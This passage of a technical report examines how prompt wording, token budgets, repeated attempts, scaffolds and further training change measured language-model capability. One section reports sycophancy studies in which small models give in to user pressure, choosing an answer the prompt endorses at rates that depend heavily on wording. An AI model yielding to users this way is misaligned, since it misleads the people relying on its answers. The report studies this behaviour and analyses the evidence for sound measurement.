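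On questions with a negation, changing the prompt could even reverse the effect of model size. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of options for questions such as "Child does not want?", where the correct answer was "marriage", not "love". With the question alone, larger models did worse in three of the four model families. With examples that showed the reasoning steps, larger models did better in all four. GPT-3's scores fell with size when the prompt contained only the question, fell and then rose with a hint, and rose throughout with the examples.

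Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task in two. The model has to know the answer to the ordinary question ("Child wants?"), and it has to notice the "not" and switch to the other option. Let q be the chance that it knows the ordinary answer and n the chance that it switches. If the two are independent, its score is

qn + (1 − q)(1 − n).

A model that never switches (n = 0) scores 1 − q, so its score falls as its knowledge improves. The invented numbers below show how the prompt can then determine the shape of the curve.

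| Model | Knows the ordinary answer (q) | Switches with a weak prompt (n) | Score | Switches with a strong prompt (n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.9 | 70% |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.9 | 82% | 1.0 | 90% |

As models get larger, their performance falls and then rises with the weak prompt but rises steadily with the strong one, even though their knowledge improves in the same way under both. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge rose fairly evenly with size, while the ability to tell negated sentences from ordinary ones appeared more suddenly, and in smaller models when the prompt was stronger.

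The examples in the strongest prompt, however, showed the model how to answer the question without the negation and then take the other option. When there are only two options, that method is enough to solve the task. The rising curve therefore shows that larger models can follow the method, but it is weaker evidence that they understand negation. The exact shapes of the curves are also uncertain, because the main results rest on 100 questions, chosen from those on which larger models did better when there was no negation.

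These experiments weaken many claims that larger models do no better on a task. If scores stay flat or fall as models grow, that shows only that larger models did no better with that prompt. A convincing claim would need tests with several quite different prompts at every model size. Still, there is no reason to expect that a different prompt will make scores rise with size on every task. For example, having models write out their steps brought no improvement on the common-sense tests that Kojima and colleagues tried.

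### Asking a question or reading probabilities

Hu and Frank's tests showed that asking a model questions can reveal less of its ability than measuring its probabilities does. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already compared the two methods on six models, three of them from the GPT-3 family, wording each question in three ways. One item compared "arrow" and "interview" as endings for "The archer released the".

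Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results in tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Exceptions included the smallest model's predictions of the last word in a sentence. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with the probabilities. Models also judged grammar more accurately when given the good and bad sentences together than one at a time.

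Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that a model lacks the grammar. This weakens claims such as that of one group of researchers, who asked GPT-3 whether unusual sentences were grammatical and concluded from its answers that it had a "critical lack of understanding" of even common words. But Hu and Levy gave their models no examples, and a few might have closed much of the gap.

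Hu and Levy's method is hard to apply to many commercial models because it needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped letting outsiders look up the probability of a token of their choice in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Current models

Wording now seems to matter less for questions with a definite answer, such as school mathematics. It still matters a great deal in tests of how a model behaves, and when the instructions leave room for judgement.

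Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K with three prompts. One gave only the problem, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must not use outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Problems | Problem alone | Step by step | Strict rules |
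|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this pattern the "Prompting Inversion". The strict rules helped GPT-4o avoid unnecessary assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a lemonade seller sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 more "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 gave no answer, on the grounds that "the same price" might mean Monday's total.

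The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak. Their lead over the step-by-step prompt comes from four problems, each attempted once, and the answer key for one of them is wrong. That problem asks for the next term in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and the key gives 18. The differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 point to 17, which is what GPT-4o answered with the step-by-step prompt. Correcting the key would halve the lead. The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger, because a difference of 79 errors against 48 on the full test would be unlikely by chance.

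Asking for steps raised GPT-5's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 30 points for the GPT-3 descendant in 2022, but GPT-5 had few errors to correct. The request removed about a third of the errors on GSM8K in 2022 and 39% of GPT-5's errors. Some of the errors removed for GPT-5 may have been marking errors, because Khan's program took the last number in any reply that had no clearly marked answer, and the prompt with only the problem never asked for a clearly stated one. Even so, a small gain in points on a nearly solved test doesn't prove that prompts have stopped mattering on harder tests.

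Other studies also find smaller effects than those of 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave 15 models ten sets of examples in ten different orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. Fourteen of the models had between 0.5 and 27 billion weights, and the smaller of these tended to vary more, though not in every family. The other, a small commercial model called GPT-5 nano, varied by 2.3 points when the order changed. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, a 37-point drop like the one in the film-review example would be extremely rare.

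Li and colleagues also used separate questions for choosing and scoring. They tried 128 orders of the examples on one set of questions and scored the best order on 500 others. On tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, it was 99% as accurate as the order that did best on those 500. About 250 questions were enough to choose it. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on MATH, so this kind of tuning improves the score on one test without producing a generally better prompt.

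Training models to follow instructions has reduced the need for carefully chosen examples, but phrasing still affects how well the models perform. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models can still be sensitive to the phrasing of a request, the division of a conversation into turns, the requested output format and the available tools. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which format still affected GPT-4's performance, but less than it affected GPT-3.5's. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another in which models trained on instructions did consistently worse when the instructions used phrasings absent from their training.

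The largest recent effects come from tests of whether a model gives in to its user. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how often models chose an answer that the prompt endorsed. On 48 items in Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time with one wording and 4.2% with a paraphrase. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with 12 wordings of pressure from the user, which two people wrote before seeing any replies. On average, the models gave way 13, 22 and 29 points less often with these than with the standard wording. For one model, the rates for individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard rate to 8 points above it.

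Some ways of insisting are more persuasive than others, so the wording is part of what the researcher wants to measure in such tests. A single figure for how easily a model gives in therefore means very little without the prompt. Qwen3-8B and the models in *Knowledge After Collapse* are all small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the leading models may well give in less easily.

Instructions that leave room for judgement cause a similar problem. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same data on gene activity and asked them to pick out the most important genes. Two nearly identical prompts produced systematically different lists, even though each prompt gave almost the same list every time. A tester who repeated only one of them would have thought the result very reliable. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding partly to a real difference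 in the instructions.

Giving a model a role can disrupt the format of its answers. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025), which had models answer science questions as if in altered states of mind, suggests that a strong persona can override their training to follow a required format. A score may then drop only because the marking program couldn't find the answer. Roles did not always help in 2022 either. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3% on MultiArith, eight points less than "Let's think step by step." Khan's "reasoning engine" prompt doesn't isolate the effect of a role on newer models, because it also added strict rules. A clean test would change only the role and include a manual check of any answers the marking program couldn't read.

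## Experiments on computing budgets, tools and repeated attempts

A good prompt doesn't help if the testers stop the model before it has finished. Most testers limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, since long runs cost money, and they count an unfinished run as a failure. The limit often covers the tokens the agent reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its record of the task at every step, so a single run can use millions of tokens.

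### Scores at different budgets

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much of models' ability tests miss because of these limits. Its researchers gradually raised the token budget and recorded how many tasks each model solved at each point. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software tasks by about 25%. Among AISI's own security tasks, such as breaking into a test system to find a hidden piece of text, about 8% took models more than 10 million tokens to solve.

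AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier trial with the company Irregular in which each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a model solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling, it would solve about 58% with 50 million tokens, but gaining another 28 points would take a budget of 2.5 billion. A single run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

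*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's results in full. In the main experiment, six OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted each task ten times. When a model's record of its work got too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. Models could also keep submitting new answers. The table shows what the models gained from larger budgets than other testers usually allow.

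| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
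| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on software are consistent with the 25% rise, because the usual limits there are already high and most of the improvement comes at smaller budgets. METR (2026) similarly found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget on software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems.

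On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and a model can't test medical advice that way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the older model marking the answers may have missed improvements.

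Runs often ended before they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model gave three equivalent answers in a row. When models got no feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. Raising the token limit further would have made little difference to these runs.

### Time horizons

A *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls, the chance of success is

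1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

A model with h = 8 hours and b = 1 succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

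Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the time a person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Token use grew as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and the power is 1, a limit of 2.5 million is enough for a two-hour task but not for a four-hour one, even if the model could finish it with more tokens. One AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

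AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These estimates rise much faster than the fitted relation, which allows at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour and a 40-fold increase from an hour to a working week. The fitted relation may be too flat for long tasks, because tasks that need more tokens than the limit never get solved and so never enter the data.

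Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. According to the fitted relation, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so the token limit was a large constraint but not the only one.

A low token limit also makes progress look slower, because it holds back newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate, made at the lower limit, that the security horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

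Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI hasn't published the details, and some of this could be chance. If an older model has a 60% chance of solving a task and a newer one has an 80% chance, the newer one will score lower about one time in seven when each gets five attempts. But if the declines are real, a rising horizon doesn't guarantee that a new model can do everything the old one could.

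Estimates of these horizons are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The same proportional increase in a horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

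Most of these results come from software and security, where a program can check the answer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

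### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can spend a budget on one long attempt or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, probably because a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish a change to a large program. Newer models generally gained less from this, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse.

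These scores apply only if someone can tell which run was right. Allowing a model to resubmit raises the same problem, because the main results count any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working change kept it.

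On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was right, but by only 9.3 points when it wasn't. A programmer can often provide this feedback by running tests, but someone asking an expert-level question usually can't, because they don't know the answer.

Even a fairly good checker may accept mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. If a model is right once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts the checker accepts 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones. An accepted answer therefore has only about a 9% chance of being right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found this kind of limit in ten leading models, which often produced a right answer among several attempts but failed to choose it.

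Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can score every attempt. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 14 such problems, including one about packing shapes tightly, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared each agent's progress with what it would gain from independent fresh attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of being the best, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m). A side with ten times as many attempts therefore wins 10 times out of 11, equivalent to a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale.

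At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens because they learned from earlier attempts in the session. Later their gains shrank, and the tokens would have been better used on a fresh start. This shift came at about 38 million tokens on the packing problem. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing difficulty abandoning it.

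### A selector that never makes a mistake

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) had 21 models answer every question in 16 benchmarks ten times. They calculated that sending each question to the model most likely to get it right would remove, on average, 54% of the errors made by the best single model on each benchmark. A perfect judge that picked a correct answer whenever the 210 answers to a question included one would remove 82%.

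The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is misleading, because the 82% is the share of errors removed. It is also an average of 16 percentages, and a rise from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts in it as removing all the errors. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, which removes 73% of the errors.

Nobody could use this judge, because it has to know the right answers already. Even though Fowler and colleagues treat it as free, the average cost per question rises from about 17 cents to $9.34, because all 21 models have to answer ten times. The 54% figure doesn't require a judge to read the answers, but it requires knowing in advance each model's chance of success on each question. Fowler and colleagues estimated each chance from ten answers. They corrected for the luck in picking the highest of 21 estimates, but in their simulations the basic formula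 behind the correction fitted well only with about 50 answers.

Guessing alone can produce some of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, selecting with a perfect judge gave a score of 100% with one answer from each of the 21 models. The questions have four options, so 21 blind guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time. The programming results are more informative, because random text hardly ever passes a program's tests. On TerminalBench, the best single model solved 40.8% of tasks, and at least one of the 210 attempts succeeded on 74.2%. Good tests, where they exist, can also be used for much of the judging.

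So 82% is an upper bound on what selection could add to these answers, not on what the models could do with more tokens or better tools.

### What tools and scaffolds add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure very different techniques on one scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a technique as a model trained with a larger amount, C′, does without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests.

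| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | more than 20 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 | 10 |
| A scaffold that runs the model as an agent, on programming problems | more than 10 | about 80 |
| A trained checker that picks one of 100 answers, on mathematics | more than 26 | 200 |

These figures are rough lower bounds that Davidson and colleagues estimated from other researchers' results. Each applies only to certain tests, whereas extra training usually improves a model at many things. For example, a calculator may help with arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in training would, but not help with translation at all. The figures are also out of date because developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, so adding these techniques again should help less.

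METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programming tools, and found that neither tool gave a significantly longer time horizon. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of scores across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Scaffolds had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

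Other comparisons show large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks fell from 67% to 40% when the scaffold was changed. That is a difference of only four tasks, because the test had 15 tasks and GPT-4o attempted each one once.

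A likely explanation is that an unsuitable scaffold can hide a lot of ability, while several suitable ones give similar results. METR checked for faults in its set-up and re-scored runs where the marking program had rejected correct answers because of a stray space. More tools don't always improve results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

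*Harness-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models depended less on their scaffolds when the pass mark was 0.8, but not when it was 1. It tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. The correlation between a model's strength and how much its results varied between scaffolds was −0.73 with the lower pass mark and +0.16 with the higher one. A strong model may get most of a task right with almost any scaffold but still need a suitable one to complete it perfectly.

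### Giving people and models a fair comparison

People's scores depend on time and tools too. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the models, but it asks them to work quickly and leaves failed attempts out of the average time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR's testers are also new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knew the software would often finish sooner, so using such employees' times would lower the horizons.

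Whether a person or a model does better can also depend on how much time they have. Liu and colleagues gave agents a problem from a past programming contest that had lasted many days. The agents improved quickly at first but levelled off within a day. The ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites another contest comparison with the same pattern.

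This is good evidence that excellent programmers keep learning about a problem after an agent has stopped making much progress, but it doesn't show that a typical programmer would overtake the agents. If Liu and colleagues took the top ten from the final rankings, they also favoured people who improved late. Picking the best entrants is like keeping the best of many attempts, so the fairest comparison would be with the best of many agent sessions. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may keep improving for longer.

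A tester can reasonably equalize conditions between an agent and a person by giving both the same hours, money or tools, and the choice may change which one wins. A deadline in hours favors an agent that works several times faster than a person, while a limit on attempts removes one of the agent's main advantages. Plotting both sets of results against time and cost would show where one overtakes the other.

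The right comparison also depends on how the result will be used. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the best it can do with ample resources. A security agency worried about hackers needs to know the best a model can do with a large budget and many attempts, and should compare that with a well-funded team of people. A manager deciding who should do a routine job needs to know the typical result of one attempt at an ordinary price, including the cost of checking it.

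## Experiments with further training

Extra attempts don't change a model's weights, so if one of them succeeds by more than luck, the model could already solve the problem. Further training does change the weights, so a higher score is harder to interpret. The base model may already have had the ability but used it too rarely for a test to detect, or the training may have taught it something new. Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because developers rely on it heavily to make models reason well.

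### Why RLVR might only reveal abilities

GRPO, the most widely used RLVR algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, say eight. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

(r − m)/s,

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every r equals m, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

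RLVR can therefore directly reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes. This is a reason to expect RLVR to reveal abilities more than it teaches them, but it isn't proof, because a model that practises on problems it can sometimes solve might get good enough to solve others that it previously couldn't.

### Curves that cross

Researchers usually approach the question by plotting a model's pass@k before and after training, with k running from one to several hundred attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on a single attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

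| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts and solves nearly every problem by 100. Training has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On one mathematics test, the largest base model started behind its trained version but led it by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

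With so many attempts, some successes could be lucky guesses. On AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 school arithmetic problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did five of six such problems on AIME. The programming results, which luck can hardly explain, showed the same crossing.

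The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues calculated the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the answers the base model was already most likely to give. They did this for only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the curves.

*Distillation*, in which a model learns to copy the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion weights scored clearly above its base model along the whole curve, which suggests it had learned solutions the base model did not have.

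### Problems gained and lost

A curve for a whole test can hide new abilities. If training brings 10 problems within reach and puts 15 others out of reach, pass@256 falls even though the model can now solve ten problems that it couldn't before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found this by following individual problems through training. Ordinary RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number dropped out as training went on. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. (A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so some of these problems may have been within reach.)

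*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. Training uses only a few attempts at each problem, so the model may commit to a common wrong approach before it produces a rare correct one.

It is also unclear what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over long solutions. If training raises the reliability of each of 30 steps from 70% to 95%, the chance of getting them all right rises from about 1 in 44,000 to 21%. The base model would have only a 0.6% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, so a researcher would almost certainly record it as newly solvable, even though the model has only got better at steps it could already do. Whether to call that teaching is partly a matter of definition, but a 1 in 44,000 chance of success is almost useless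 to someone who needs the solution.

### Adding a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models learn from problems on which GRPO alone teaches them nothing. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They picked 20 of these, had a teacher model write solutions, and trained the original model on them before running ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They repeated this three times, choosing harder problems as the model improved.

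Across the five models, the base versions failed a total of 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The published totals imply that they failed only 38 that the base versions had solved. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with plain RLVR, though the effect of plain RLVR varied widely between models. The table gives some of the pass@256 scores.

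| Model and test | Base model | Plain RLVR | With teacher and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, MATH500 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is only three problems. Even so, plain RLVR tripled the number of problems Qwen3-8B could solve, which makes its result an exception to the crossing that Yue and colleagues found.

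The gains from the full method are harder to credit to reinforcement learning, because the new solutions may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model extends what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compare their method only with the base model and plain RLVR, and these comparisons don't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the rest of the method.

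Some of their starting scores also look too low. One of the five "base" models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason from a much larger model. Yet it solved only 15% of the MATH500 problems on the first attempt, compared with 50% for the older Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. A tight limit on answer length could explain this. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers within the limit.

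Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues compared the total numbers of problems solved after ordinary RLVR, with no outside help. The studies that report new abilities followed individual problems or brought in a teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues used longer, carefully controlled training to extend what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually outperform the base model.

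Their result is therefore a poor guide to the leading systems, which have had far more reinforcement learning than the 7-billion-weight model in an academic experiment. Nobody outside the laboratories can repeat the comparison on them, because their base versions are not public.

### Choosing likely answers without training

If RLVR mostly makes a model favour answers that were already likely, changing how answers are sampled should have much the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with *power sampling*. A model normally gives a complete answer x with probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling instead draws answers in proportion to p(x)^α. Karan and Du set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

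Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time, without regard to what comes later. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show the difference with an imaginary model working out 2 + 2. The model starts by planning in 40% of cases and by guessing in the other 60%. If it plans, it does the calculation and answers 4 in 95% of cases and 5 in the rest. If it guesses, it answers 4 in 55% of cases and 5 in 45%. The table shows how often each route occurs, and its last two columns both use a power of 4.

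| Route | Normal sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, answer 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, answer 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, answer 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| **Correct in total** | 71% | 74% | 86% |

At a low temperature the model guesses even more often, because guessing is the likelier first step. Power sampling favours planning, because planning nearly always leads to the same answer while guessing splits its probability between two answers. This works only if the model's most likely answer tends to be right. If planning led to the wrong answer, 5, in 95% of cases, power sampling would give 5 about 69% of the time, whether by planning or guessing.

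A real model has far too many possible answers to list. Karan and Du therefore start from a draft, pick a random point in it and have the model rewrite everything after that point. They then choose between the old and new versions using a rule that favours the one with the larger p(x)^α and corrects for how likely the model is to propose each. Repeating this many times approximates the right probabilities. The method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal answer and doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

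These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly, with one final answer per question. The majority vote row comes from Ji and colleagues, and the other rows come from Karan and Du.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, normal sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
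| Majority vote of 16 answers | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO model was not trained on. This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the ability that GRPO seemed to add. The evidence that power sampling is the way to bring out this ability is weaker, because lowering the temperature gave 19 of the 25 points gained in mathematics, and a simple majority vote did slightly better than GRPO.

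Power sampling keeps more variety than GRPO. In Ji and colleagues' test, 62.5% of repeated answers to the same question were duplicates with their version of power sampling, and 83.3% were with GRPO. Their version takes about a tenth as long as Karan and Du's. It tries several continuations of the text at each stage and favours those that lead to likely endings.

### Random changes to the weights

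Instead of training a model further, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made up to 5,000 copies of it, added small random numbers to all the weights of each copy, and tested the copies on a small set of questions. They kept the best 50 copies and took a majority vote of their answers. For models of up to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation.

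Random changes to an untrained network would almost never help. Gan and Isola found that such changes helped more often in larger pretrained models, and that a change that improved one skill tended to harm others. They concluded that a large model's weights are surrounded by many settings that specialize in different tasks, so nearly any search will find one. They acknowledged that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

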